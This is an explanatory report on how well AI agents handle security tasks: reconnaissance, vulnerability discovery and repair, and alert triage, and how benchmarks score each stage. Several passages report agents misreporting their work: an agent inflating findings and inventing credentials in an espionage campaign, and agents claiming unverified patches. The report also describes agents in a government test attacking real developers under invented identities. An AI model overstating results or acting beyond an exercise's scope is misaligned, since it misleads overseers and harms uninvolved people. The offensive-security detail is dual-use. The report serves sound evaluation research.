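# Which computer security tasks AI agents find easiest, and why the answer varies by stage and context

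## What are the stages of security work, and how is an agent's success measured?

Computer security is the practice of protecting computers, networks and data from people who would steal, damage or hijack them. Attackers look for mistakes in software and in how people set it up. Defenders look for the same mistakes so they can fix them, and also watch for signs that someone has already broken in.

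An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. It runs a tool, such as a command line or a log file search, reads the output and chooses the next step, until it stops or is stopped. The harness is the software around the model that supplies its tools and memory and limits the time and money it can use. Security work falls into stages, and agents do far better at some than at others. The size of the gap depends partly on what a tester counts as success.

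### One flaw, from discovery to repair

Suppose a company sells garden furniture through its website. Customers can upload photographs. The program that reads them mishandles a file whose header gives the wrong size, and nobody at the company knows this.

An attacker begins with reconnaissance, which means finding out which of the target's machines answer from the internet, what software they run, and which pages accept input. The attacker then searches for a vulnerability, a flaw in software or configuration that they could use, such as the one in the photo reader. To confirm the flaw, the attacker makes a proof of concept, an input that demonstrates it, in this case a photograph that crashes the program. A crash by itself gains the attacker little, so the next step is exploitation, which means using the flaw for gain, such as reading files or running code on the web server. An attack that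 does this is called an exploit. The web server holds nothing of great value, so the attacker uses it as a foothold and moves through the network towards the customer database.

Meanwhile, detection software has sent alerts to the company's security operations centre, the team that watches its systems. The team starts with alert triage, deciding whether each alert can be closed or must go to a person for investigation. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) points out that a closed alert may get no second look, so one wrong dismissal can let an attack continue. If the analyst escalates the alert, someone investigates which machine the intruder entered first, which accounts they used and what they took. Analysts may also do threat hunting, which means searching the logs for intrusions that no alert has flagged. Containment stops the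 intrusion spreading, for instance by isolating the web server or disabling a stolen account. Investigation, containment and the clean-up afterwards together make up incident response. Finally, a developer writes a patch, a change to the photo reader that removes the flaw and still lets customers upload their pictures.

The order of the stages can differ. If the photo reader's own developers find the flaw first, its life cycle is much shorter. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) describes it in three steps: discovery, proof of concept and repair. An agent does the same work to find the flaw whoever employs it.

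### How testers score each stage

Attacks are well suited to pass-or-fail scoring. In a capture-the-flag task, the tester hides a secret string, the flag, inside a deliberately vulnerable system, and the agent succeeds only by recovering it. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) collects 40 such tasks from four professional-level competitions, covering cryptography, web security, reverse engineering (working out what a program does from its compiled form), forensics, exploitation and a miscellaneous group. The agent gets a description, some starter files and a command line in a sealed environment, and a program checks its answer against the key. Cybench measures each task's difficulty by how long the first human team took to solve it in competition, which ranges from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes.

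An agent that finds the flaw in such a task but fails at the last step scores zero, the same as one that never understood the problem. Zhang and colleagues therefore also broke the tasks into subtasks, each a question with a checkable answer, such as which file contains the login details. This can give partial credit for reconnaissance, an early step towards the flag. In their 2024 runs, OpenAI's o1-preview answered 46.8% of the subtasks on average, but captured only 10% of the flags when it worked without subtasks. Yan's *Patterns for Building Cybersecurity Evals* sets out a similar series of steps for software flaws: find the flaw, reproduce it, run unauthorised code, then reach a goal such as copying out data.

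A flag also doesn't prove that the agent took the intended route, since it may have found a shortcut that the tester overlooked. Some testers therefore have other models read the transcripts. ExploitGym, which tests whether agents can turn a crash into control of a program, uses GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 as auditors. Yan reports an agreement rate of 94% across 313 tasks.

Finding flaws in source code requires another kind of automatic check of whether an attempt worked. Programs in C and C++ manage their own memory, and many of their serious flaws involve reading or writing outside the memory the program owns. Developers can build a program with a sanitizer, a memory checker that halts the program with an error report when this happens. The agent succeeds when it submits a file that triggers the sanitizer. Shi and colleagues apply this check to 920 past vulnerabilities from 139 open-source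 projects, and the median task gives the agent 613,227 lines of code.

A memory checker detects only some flaws. For example, if the furniture shop showed one customer another customer's orders, nothing would crash. Shi and colleagues list logic errors, injection flaws, concurrency bugs and web security problems as classes that need a different check. A tester must also decide which crash counts, because an agent may find a real flaw other than the one on record. In Shi and colleagues' 2026 results, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 found and repaired some flaw in 65.9% of tasks. The figure for the same runs was 22.2% when the patch also had to stop the recorded crash.

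For a patch, the evaluator first confirms that the crashing file no longer crashes the program, then runs the developers' own test suite to see whether everything else still works. The second check depends on how well the tests cover the code in question. Shi and colleagues had an expert review that coverage, and the expert rejected 26% of the candidate tasks that had reached that stage. Even then, a small fraction of shallow patches passed. These put a guard at the line where the program crashed but left the underlying mistake in place. Vals AI, a company that builds tests of models, adds hidden checks that compare the patched program's behaviour with that of the maintainers' own repair. In one of its examples, from the XML library libxml2, some patches treat the symptom, while a GPT-5.5 patch changes the parser's internals and passes.

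Alert triage needs two measures, recall and precision. Recall is the share of real attack alerts that the agent escalates, and precision is the share of its escalations that are real attacks. Tsegai and colleagues measured both on ALERT-BENCH, which replays recorded company logs. The agent receives one alert, searches the logs, and then escalates or dismisses the alert. Of the 1,247 alerts in their sample, 225 came from a staged attack and 1,022 from ordinary activity. An agent that dismissed everything would be right 82% of the time and send analysts no work, but its recall would be zero. Testers therefore have to report missed attacks alongside the share of alerts that still reach a person.

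Precision also depends on the base rate, the share of all alerts that are real attacks. If an agent escalates 90% of attack alerts and 5% of harmless ones, about 80% of its escalations would be correct on the ALERT-BENCH mix, where 18% of alerts are real. If only ten of 10,000 alerts were real, the same agent would escalate nine of them along with roughly 500 false alarms, a precision under 2%. The second mix is closer to real working conditions, since Tsegai and colleagues describe centres that process tens of thousands of alerts a day with a negligible fraction of confirmed break-ins.

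Recall can also mislead because it gives every attack alert equal weight. In ALERT-BENCH, 220 of the 225 attack alerts come from two kinds of scanning at the start of the attack, and only two come from the moment the intruder gains administrator rights. An agent could miss those two alerts and lose less than one percentage point of recall.

Investigation and incident response often end in a written report, whose quality can't be judged by a crash or a captured flag. Testers can instead write a rubric, a list of points that a good answer should contain, and have a second model grade the agent's report against it. For the furniture company, the rubric might list the web server as the entry point, the stolen account, and the machines the intruder reached. An agent gets no credit for a correct finding that the rubric's writer did not think of. The grader may also accept the agent's claims without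 checking them. In failed runs on their coding tasks, Shi and colleagues saw agents claim a successful patch without having verified it and emphasize the intermediate steps that had worked. A grader that sees only the final report could reward this. Containment plans are also hard to grade because a plan can look sensible on paper and still shut the shop on its busiest day.

Multiple-choice exams are cheap to run, but they measure security knowledge rather than success at security tasks. *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (Sanz-Gómez, Mayoral-Vilches et al., 2025) reports that models scored around 70% on knowledge questions and 20 to 40% in attack-and-defence contests, where each side must protect its own services while attacking the other's.

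### Four senses of "easy"

Most published results are success rates, so a task counts as easy if the agent usually succeeds. The rate depends heavily on how long the tester lets the agent work. Shi and colleagues gave each run 90 minutes and $10, and Claude Opus 4.6 found and repaired a flaw in 37.9% of tasks. Without the cost limit, it managed 62.6%. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the testing company Irregular, reports the same effect. Raising the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens, the small chunks of text that models read and write, let agents solve about another 8% of AISI's tasks. Each doubling of the limit added roughly the same amount to the success rate.

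A task can also be easy in the sense that it is cheap to complete. Irregular measures this by cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that worked. Cost per success starts high because very short runs almost never succeed. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again once the extra money goes into runs that have already gone wrong. Cost can also differ between models that succeed equally often. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, compares Claude Opus 4.6 with GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, on tasks that both solved at every attempt. Opus cost $15.17 per task and GLM $6.12.

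An overall success rate also doesn't show how repeatable an agent's successes are. A rate of 50% over ten tasks can mean that the agent always solves five and never solves the other five, or that it solves each of them half the time. The difference matters to anyone who wants to leave the agent to work unsupervised, but scoring rules can hide it. When Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-4o three attempts at each Cybench task and kept the best, its unguided score rose from 12.5% to 17.5%. The best of three may be good enough for an attacker who can retry without penalty, but a defender triaging an alert normally gets one attempt. MHBench, a test on simulated networks that Yan describes, separately reports whether an agent ever captured a valuable machine and in how many trials it did so.

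Finally, a task may be easy because the agent needs little help. In a guided task, the tester tells the agent where to look or what question to answer, and some tests offer several levels of help. CyberGym, an earlier test on which CyberGym-E2E builds, has four. At the lowest level the agent gets only the code, and the higher levels add, in turn, a description of the flaw, a record of the crash, and the developers' own patch. Help does not always raise a score. With subtasks to guide it, GPT-4o rose from 12.5% to 17.5% on Cybench in a single attempt, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 17.5% to 15.0%. Cybench has 40 tasks, so these are differences of only two tasks and one, which is weak evidence.

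An invented example shows how these senses can differ. An agent tries to repair ten known flaws and judges ten alerts, five times each, for 50 runs of each kind. A repair run costs $4 and an alert run costs 10 cents. The agent fixes eight of the flaws every time and never fixes the other two. It judges four alerts correctly every time, but its answers on the other six vary from run to run.

| | Repairing ten known flaws | Judging ten alerts |
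|---|---|---|
| Successful runs out of 50 | 40 (80%) | 35 (70%) |
| Cost per success | $5.00 | $0.14 |
| Cases with the same result on all five runs | 10 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Help that the agent receives | crash report and crashing file | the alert alone |

Repair is easier than triage for an agent when measured by success rate and repeatability, but triage is easier when measured by cost and how much help the agent needs. A company that faces 20,000 alerts a day might reasonably consider cost first, while one that cannot afford a person to check the agent's output might start with repeatability.

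### Task length in human time

Success rates on different sets of tasks are hard to compare, so AISI also expresses capability as a length of time, using a method described in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026). AISI's narrow suite has 96 self-contained tasks, such as reverse engineering a program or attacking a web application, at four skill levels, from technically minded beginner to expert with more than ten years' experience. AISI assigns each task the time a human expert would need. It timed people on more than a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. It then runs a model on the whole suite, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, and estimates the model's cyber time horizon, which is the task length at which the model succeeds 80% of the time.

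Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had a horizon of 16 minutes. On tasks like those in the suite, it would succeed four times in five when the task takes an expert 16 minutes, however long the model itself runs. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had revised this to 4.7 months. Leaving out any single model kept the February estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Another group, Lyptus Research, tested models against ten security professionals. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, Lyptus put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex at about three hours and the doubling time since 2024 at 5.7 months. The three-hour figure is not comparable with AISI's 16 minutes, because Lyptus tested newer models and used a 50% success rate, a lower bar that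 yields a longer horizon from the same results.

How long a task takes people is a rough guide to how hard an agent will find it. This guide worked well in 2024, when no agent that Zhang and colleagues tested solved an unguided Cybench task that had taken the first human team to solve it more than 11 minutes. But AISI cautions that models struggle with some tasks that people finish quickly and complete others that people find difficult.

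By May 2026, the bigger problem was that the tasks had become too short. The longest in AISI's suite would take an expert 12 hours, and only six would take eight hours or more. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved all six at every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and on the sixth once AISI removed the token limit. Because the models almost never failed the longest tasks, AISI could not tell at what task length either model's reliability would start to fall. It kept the token limit partly so that it could still calculate a time horizon. Before April 2025, no model could complete any of the suite's expert-level tasks. In April 2026, AISI reported that Mythos Preview succeeded on them 73% of the time, with a budget of up to 50 million tokens.

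Cybench scores have also risen sharply. In the 2024 paper, the best unguided score on a single attempt was 17.5%, by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic's 2026 figures, reproduced in hugobowne's notes on the company's system card, give both Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview 100%, and Anthropic considers the test saturated. When several models score near the maximum, a test can hide real differences between them. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, argues that the tests first used to compare GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview had this problem, and that Mythos Preview's large lead in writing exploits became clear only on newer, harder tests.

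In Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (July 2026), David Slater of the security company Armadin says its agents beat every public cyber benchmark within four weeks, with the help of extra training and human expertise. Armadin sells AI-run attack testing, so he benefits if public tests look weak, but AISI's results on short, isolated tasks are consistent with his claim. Slater wants tests that measure longer attacks in realistic surroundings and how much effort they take. AISI already runs some longer attacks on simulated company networks and plans to add active defences to them.

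## How well do agents map a target before attacking it?

Reconnaissance maps the target before an attack. *From Capabilities to Performance* (2025), a study of language models in penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses), lists the usual technical tasks. The tester identifies the machines, the software they run and the network ports that accept connections. On web servers, the tester also looks for directories that no page links to and reads page code for hidden addresses. An attacker who plans to trick someone into helping also needs names and accounts.

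At the furniture company, this work might turn up the web server, a mail server, a staff login page and a test copy of the shop that a developer left running two years ago. The attacker must then decide which of these matter. The test copy may matter more than it seems to, because it could be running the oldest software with nobody watching it. Four entries are easy to rank, but a large firm's map can have thousands.

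### Why it looks easy, and why few tests score it

Scanning a target suits agents in some ways, because the standard tools are old and their manuals and many worked examples are public. Each command uses few resources and returns text, and an agent can repeat a scan that fails. In *AutoPenBench* (2024), a test of penetration-testing agents, the GPT-4o agent found the target machine in every task built around real-world vulnerabilities, but it learned what the machine ran in only 55% of them. When it did, it picked the right attack from a public library 83% of the time.

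Scoring an agent's map of a target requires a complete answer key written in advance, whereas a captured flag is enough to show that an attack succeeded. Most testers score the final result instead of the map. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) catalogues 19 benchmark papers, and the main measure for InterCode, CVE-Bench, HackWorld and ExploitGym is the rate of successful attacks or solved tasks. *PentestEval* (Yang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) examined five earlier attack systems and found that their developers had evaluated all five by final outcome.

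Yang and colleagues score the stages separately, but they too do not test models on basic mapping. A fixed set of ordinary scanning tools collects the ports, versions and pages, so every model starts from the same profile of the target. The researchers treat this scanning as standard procedure and use the models only for work that normally needs an expert, starting with interpreting the profile.

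### From a list of services to a list of weaknesses

PentestEval has 346 tasks in 12 vulnerable web scenarios. Yang and colleagues gave the tasks to nine models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude 3.7, and compared the answers with those of human experts. The first task was to list the target's possible weaknesses. The score is the number of weaknesses on both the model's list and the experts' list, divided by the number on at least one of them. If the experts list ten weaknesses and the model lists twelve, with six in common, the score is 6 out of 16, or 0.38.

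The nine models averaged 0.29. Their average recall was 0.45, so they missed more than half of the weaknesses the experts listed, and their precision was 0.39, so most of the weaknesses they listed were not on the experts' list. Claude 3.7 had the best recall, at 0.71. On the next task, discarding weaknesses that could not apply to the target, the average overlap was 0.55. When choosing what to attack first, the models averaged 0.25 on a scale where 1 means full agreement with the experts. Sorting the weaknesses by their standard severity scores, without a language model, gave 0.245.

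Scores varied widely by scenario. The models averaged 0.55 and 0.61 on two scenarios but stayed below 0.10 on three others, where most of the weaknesses have no entry in CVE, the public catalogue that numbers known vulnerabilities. Yang and colleagues note that models collect catalogued flaws easily because the entries follow a fixed format. All nine models are now old, so the absolute scores probably understate what current agents can do. The gap between catalogued and uncatalogued weaknesses may persist in newer models, which also have less information about flaws nobody has written up.

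*Decoupling Reconnaissance and Exploitation* (Yu, Li and colleagues, June 2026) tests newer models and scores the two stages one after the other. An agent first had to examine a vulnerable web application and identify the CVE number of its flaw. If it failed, the testers told it the number and let it try the attack. The testers ran five harnesses with Gemini 3 Pro on 50 known flaws, with and without a knowledge base of verified examples.

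| Harness | Named the flaw, no knowledge base | Exploited the flaw, no knowledge base | Named the flaw, with knowledge base | Exploited the flaw, with knowledge base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hexstrike-AI | 54% | 66% | 90% | 90% |
| CyberStrikeAI | 58% | 58% | 86% | 80% |
| RedAmon | 56% | 58% | 86% | 74% |
| Decepticon | 48% | 48% | 88% | 70% |
| NeuroSploit | 52% | 54% | 84% | 62% |

In tests by Yu and colleagues, reconnaissance and exploitation seem to have been about equally hard for an unaided agent, and a knowledge base of known flaws seems to have helped reconnaissance more. The paper concludes that agents are much better at exploitation, which reaches 90%, than at reconnaissance, which stays around 50%, but the 90% comes from a harness with the knowledge base and the 50% from harnesses without it. Without the knowledge base, exploitation leads by 12 points in one harness and by two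 points or less in the other four. With it, reconnaissance scores at least as high as exploitation in every harness. The testers also corrected an agent's reconnaissance before scoring its attack, which gave exploitation an advantage.

The study gives firmer support to a narrower claim, that agents can sometimes exploit flaws they fail to identify on their own. In 51 cases without the knowledge base, an agent failed to name the flaw but exploited it once the testers supplied its catalogue number. An ordinary pass-or-fail test would have recorded all 51 as failed attacks. Yu and colleagues attribute the misses mainly to agents losing the relevant details in long, messy scan output. Their measure tests more than mapping, though, because an agent that listed every service correctly but could not name the catalogue entry scored nothing.

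How well agents do at reconnaissance also depends on when in a test it happens. In *Towards Automated Penetration Testing* (2024), where people carried out the steps that models suggested, reconnaissance looked like the easiest kind of task for both GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, but most of it came early in a test. Among tasks in the second half of each test, it was the hardest kind for Llama, while exploitation remained the hardest for GPT-4o. After several steps, the agent has to search the system again while keeping track of a long history of earlier output, which is a different job from mapping it from outside.

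### Recognising a flaw instead of searching for one

A methodical tester lists all the pages and inputs of a website before attacking any of them. *Watching Agents Work*, a study Koyalwar presented at the BSides Las Vegas 2026 security conference, found that models mostly don't work this way. Koyalwar gave them 54 vulnerable web targets, with no source code, no hints and a minimal instruction to attack the site, and then read the records of the runs. The closed models were Anthropic's, up to Claude Opus 4.8, and the open ones were Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and two versions of DeepSeek V4.

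In most successful runs, the model guessed which vulnerability to test on a particular page without exploring the site first. Its reasoning included remarks such as "this screams SSRF" (a flaw that lets an outsider make a server send requests on their behalf). The models recognised a familiar kind of flaw rather than a familiar product. Koyalwar reports that the guesses almost always worked, and that they were cheaper and faster than exploring the site systematically.

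He also read all 54 eligible failures by hand. Only one happened because the model did not find the flaw. In 46, the model attacked the right flaw but could not complete the attack. On this evidence, these models rarely failed because of reconnaissance. Irregular saw a similar pattern in GLM-5.2, one of the same open models. In Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, GLM-5.2 often completed reconnaissance or an early exploitation stage but solved none of the challenges in one suite.

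Different test requirements may help explain the apparent conflict between Koyalwar's result and the 50% that Yu and colleagues measured. Koyalwar's models only had to attack the right flaw, whereas Yu and colleagues' agents had to give its catalogue number before they began. Most of Koyalwar's models are also newer. His targets are separate web challenges, each written around a flaw, so there is little to map and always a flaw to find. A company network is not guaranteed to contain one, and a model that follows its first good guess may never look at the rest of the network.

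### What agents did in a real campaign

The most detailed public account of agents mapping real organisations is Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). In mid-September 2025 the company detected an operation by a group it calls GTG-1002 and attributes to the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins.

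People chose the targets, and Claude mapped them with almost no guidance. It worked on several organisations at once and listed hundreds of services and access points. In one of the successful break-ins, it also mapped the internal network across several address ranges and identified databases and workflow systems as valuable.

The human operators returned at a few decision points to approve the move from reconnaissance to active exploitation, the use of stolen credentials, and the final choice of what data to take. In one sequence that Anthropic describes, from the first scan to a foothold, the agent worked for one to four hours and the human for two to ten minutes. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work across the whole operation, but gives no separate figure for mapping.

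Anthropic found that Claude frequently overstated its findings to the operators and occasionally made up data. Claude claimed to have obtained credentials that did not work, and it presented publicly available information as a critical discovery. The second mistake is particularly relevant to reconnaissance because the information was real but Claude misjudged its value. The operators had to check every claimed result, which used up some of the time they had saved. Anthropic does not say how often these errors occurred. It could see only the group's use of Claude, so its account is good evidence of how much the agents mapped but not of what they missed.

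### Maps with gaps

An agent gets no error message when it overlooks a machine. A memory checker reports a crash, and capturing a flag ends the task, but if a scan finds 190 of a company's 200 machines, nothing in the results shows that ten are missing. The agent, or the person who set its budget, has to decide when to stop. Tests can measure recall, the share of machines found, only because the testers already have the full list.

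How much a gap in the map matters depends on who is using it. Suppose the furniture company has ten machines reachable from the internet, and an agent finds all of them except the forgotten test copy. An attacker needs only one way in, so nine may be enough. If the company ran the same agent to find out what to fix, it would believe it had checked everything while its weakest machine stayed exposed. Going straight for a likely flaw therefore suits the attacker much better than the company.

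Using several different agents can fill some of the gaps in the map. In Koyalwar's study, Kimi K3 was the strongest open model and solved 45 of the 54 targets. The other three open models solved seven that it had missed, bringing the total to 52. These figures count solved targets rather than mapped machines, but they suggest that different models overlook different things. A combined list may still be incomplete, since all the agents may miss the same machine.

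### Maps that include the wrong people

An agent's map can also include things that do not belong to the target. AISI's *Incident Report* describes this happening in a test between 25 and 28 July 2026. AISI ran seven models 122 times on two cyber ranges, the simulated networks it uses to test attacks. It gave the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, targeting real people and organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

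The most serious case began with a reconnaissance error. A diagram from AISI's technical report, reproduced in Willison (2026), shows that a Mythos 5 agent searched GitHub for keywords related to the exercise, found a real project and treated it as part of the task. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the agent mistook two unconnected software developers for legitimate targets because of coincidental matches in keywords and internet domain records. It then tried to get malicious code into the project, using invented identities to press for approval. A maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting real-world harm.

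AISI cannot yet say how far the agent treated the developers as fictional. According to iTnews, the agent judged at one point that GitHub was probably real, yet it appears to have concluded that the developers were part of the scenario. A faulty prompt also contributed in some runs by leading the agent to assume that no solution existed within the intended limits, although AISI saw the same behaviour in some runs where the agent had the instructions it needed. The ten runs do not show how often agents mistake their targets, because AISI counted several kinds of unsanctioned action and says it cannot estimate how likely they are elsewhere.

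Similar mix-ups have happened in other tests. Business Standard describes one in which a configuration error gave an OpenAI model internet access during testing by Irregular. The name of a fictional target matched a real domain, and the model broke into the real website. Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found three incidents in which Claude models had gained access to real organisations. The prompts had told the models that they had no internet access, so they could reasonably treat whatever they reached as part of the exercise.

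The three Claude models responded differently to signs that the systems were real. Opus 4.7 identified them as real and carried on. Mythos 5 also identified them as real, but then went back to treating the exercise as a simulation. An internal research model stopped, though later than Anthropic would have liked. Human penetration testers avoid this problem by first agreeing a list of permitted addresses with the owner. AISI is now building finer network controls into its cyber ranges to give agents the access they need for a realistic test without open access to other people's systems.

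## Is finding a vulnerability harder than fixing one?

CyberGym-E2E, released in June 2026, offers the most direct comparison of finding and fixing vulnerabilities. Shi and colleagues tested agents on the same set of flaws with and without a record of the crash, and every agent did much better at fixing flaws than at finding them. The answer is less clear for live software, because agents now find flaws there faster than maintainers fix them.

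### The same flaws with and without the crash

The 920 flaws come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that feeds open-source programs large amounts of malformed input and records what makes them crash. Developers have since fixed all the flaws, so the agent works on the code as it was just before each fix.

In the patch-only setting, the agent gets the crashing file and the crash log, which names the line where the program failed, and only has to write the patch. In the end-to-end setting, the agent gets the code and the tools to build it, and must find a flaw, make a file that crashes the program, and write a patch. Both settings limit the agent to $10 and 90 minutes.

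An end-to-end attempt goes through four checks. The agent's file must crash the original program, the patch must stop that crash, and the developers' tests must still pass. An agent that passes these three checks has found and repaired a flaw. The testers then run the crashing file from the historical record on the patched program to see whether the agent repaired the recorded flaw or a different one. Shi and colleagues count either result as a success. The table shows results for the newer models, each in its own maker's harness. Each end-to-end row counts only attempts that also passed the checks above it.

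| | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.6, no cost limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch-only: success | 87.1% | 83.0% | 84.1% | 85.8% |
| End-to-end: crashed the program | 67.9% | 47.4% | 39.7% | 66.3% |
| End-to-end: stopped that crash | 66.2% | 44.3% | 39.5% | 65.0% |
| End-to-end: tests still passed | 65.9% | 43.8% | 37.9% | 62.6% |
| End-to-end: stopped the recorded crash too | 22.2% | 20.5% | 15.7% | 26.2% |

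GPT-5.4 patched 87.1% of the flaws when it had the crash, but completed only 65.9% of the tasks when it had to find a flaw itself. Under the standard limits, the three models' scores differ by about four points at patching and 28 points at producing a crash. Much of the difference between the two jobs comes from the information the agent starts with. The median repair changes seven lines in one file, and the agent can use the crash log to see roughly where to look. Without the log, it has a median of over 600,000 lines to search.

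The drop from 87.1% to 65.9% probably understates how much harder finding a flaw is than fixing one, because a patch-only agent must repair one particular flaw, while an end-to-end agent can choose any flaw it finds. GPT-5.4 found and repaired the recorded flaw in only 22.2% of tasks, but that figure overstates the difficulty of finding, since the agent had no reason to keep searching once it had a flaw that worked.

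### What happens once an agent has found a flaw

GPT-5.4 crashed the program in 67.9% of tasks and went on to a passing patch in 65.9%, so it patched about 97% of the flaws it found. It never produced a crash in 32.1% of tasks, which accounts for most of its 34.1% failure rate. Older models patched a smaller share of the flaws they found. Opus 4.5 produced a crash in 24.9% of tasks and a passing patch in 19.2%, or about 77% of the flaws it found, and GPT-5.2-Codex patched about 69%. Shi and colleagues ran these older models on only the first 615 tasks. More than half of Opus 4.5's runs also hit the $10 limit, so some may have produced a crash but run out of budget before repairing the flaw.

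The 97% overstates GPT-5.4's skill at patching. The model repaired only 87.1% of flaws in the patch-only setting, where it had the crash log from the start. The gap is likely a selection effect, because the flaws an agent finds may be easier to fix than the ones it misses.

Suppose a program has 100 flaws, 60 simple and 40 complex, and an agent can repair every simple flaw and 40% of the complex ones. Given the full list, it would repair 76. When it has to find the flaws itself, it finds 50 simple ones and five complex ones and repairs 52 of those 55, or 95%. Its repair rate is higher even though it is no better at patching, because its search missed most of the complex flaws.

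The high rate may have other causes. An agent that found a flaw itself may understand it better than one that starts from a log, and the crash it caused may be easier to stop than the recorded one. The published figures can't separate these explanations. But if selection explains much of the high rate, a model that found the remaining third of the flaws would repair less than 97% of them.

Both patching figures are also slightly too high because Shi and colleagues count shallow patches as successes if they pass every check. They advise treating an agent's patch as a candidate for review, which makes sense because a patch can pass its tests and still fail under a later attack.

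### What more money, a better harness and a second attempt change

Extra money helps agents find flaws much more than it helps them write patches. Removing the cost limit raised Opus 4.6's end-to-end score by nearly 25 points but its patch-only score by only 1.7. Time also mattered, at least for some models. With no cost limit, Opus 4.5 completed 13.9% of tasks within 30 minutes, 23.2% within an hour and 34.1% within 90 minutes. It gained more in the last half hour than in the one before, so it might well have kept improving. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 10.6% after an hour and did not improve after that.

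The harness also affects finding proportionally more than patching. Sonnet 4.5 crashed the program in 18.1% of tasks when it ran in Claude Code and in 9.3% when it ran in OpenHands, an open-source harness. Its patch-only scores were proportionally closer, at 77.4% and 68.9%. Shi and colleagues trace the gap to how the harnesses read code. OpenHands tends to load whole files, which fills the model's limited working memory, while Claude Code searches for a pattern and reads only the lines around it. This difference matters less when a crash log already points to the right file.

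In another experiment, the researchers had the agent retry the tasks it had failed, starting afresh with a summary of its earlier attempt and an explanation of why the result had failed the checks. Opus 4.5, again with no cost limit, rose from 34.1% to 41.2%, and Sonnet 4.5 from 10.6% to 15.4%. According to Shi and colleagues, agents that retry without this guidance mostly repeat the same mistakes. The researchers also read 200 of Opus 4.5's runs. In some failures, the agent found the faulty code but could not work out how input reached it. In others, it filled its memory with long output, gave up after a few wrong guesses, or tried inputs almost at random.

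CyberGym-E2E covers only memory errors in C and C++ programs, and a fuzzing service had already found every one of these errors by automatic testing. Its results are therefore weak evidence about flaws that such testing misses.

### Discovery in software that people use now

Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026, and several stronger models have followed. One later score is much higher, but it measures how often an agent can reproduce a known flaw, so it is not evidence about discovery. *Hardening JavaScript Programs against LLM-Based Vulnerability Detection* (2026) cites this score, a success rate of 84.5% on the original CyberGym, for Claude Code with GLM-5.3, an open model from August 2026.

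Searches of current software are better evidence. In February 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026), Opus 4.6 found more than 500 previously unknown high-severity flaws in open-source libraries, with little or no prompting. The same model found and repaired the recorded flaw in only 15.7% of CyberGym-E2E tasks. The two results are compatible because a model with a low success rate per attempt can still find many flaws if the software has plenty of them and the model makes enough attempts.

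The numbers have grown a great deal since. Anthropic's vulnerability disclosure dashboard (2026) lists 37,966 candidate flaws that Claude models had found in open-source software by 2 November 2026. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 94.2% of those as real. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a review of the published evidence on AI vulnerability research, reports similar rates for other systems. In October 2026, for example, an agent running the open model DeepSeek V4 Pro examined one company's production code, and 94.5% of its reports proved true.

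These percentages measure precision. Nobody knows the recall because there is no full list of a live program's flaws, which is why Lbath and colleagues rated systems by precision. The success rates in CyberGym-E2E are closer to recall, so a model could score 94% on one measure and 22% on the other without contradiction.

A better model sometimes finds vulnerabilities that another agent missed in the same software. Techzine reports that Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Claude Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. The two versions are close together, so Opus 4.6 had probably searched much of the same code and missed most of the vulnerabilities. Later models don't find everything either. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model, from September 2026, still left most of the medium and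 hard challenges unsolved on FrontierCyber, where success can require finding a new flaw in real software.

Repairs have not kept up with these discoveries. Of the 5,087 flaws that Anthropic had reported to maintainers by November, it knew of patches for 629, about 12%. Anthropic says human review is what limits how many flaws it can report. The reported total also needs to be treated with caution, because it fell between October and November after Anthropic discovered that many of its reports were duplicates (*About this dashboard*, 2026). In May 2026, when the dashboard's numbers were much smaller, The Hacker News (2026) quoted Anthropic on "the relative ease of finding vulnerabilities compared with the difficulty of fixing them".

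This differs from CyberGym-E2E, where fixing was the easy part, because "fixing" includes more work outside the benchmark. On the benchmark, an agent writes a patch and a program checks it within minutes. In an open-source project, a maintainer, often with little time to spare, has to read the report, decide whether it matters, review the patch and release a new version. Pesoli (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, argues that the bottleneck now includes all of this work, because the number of people who do it does not grow as fast as the number of reports.

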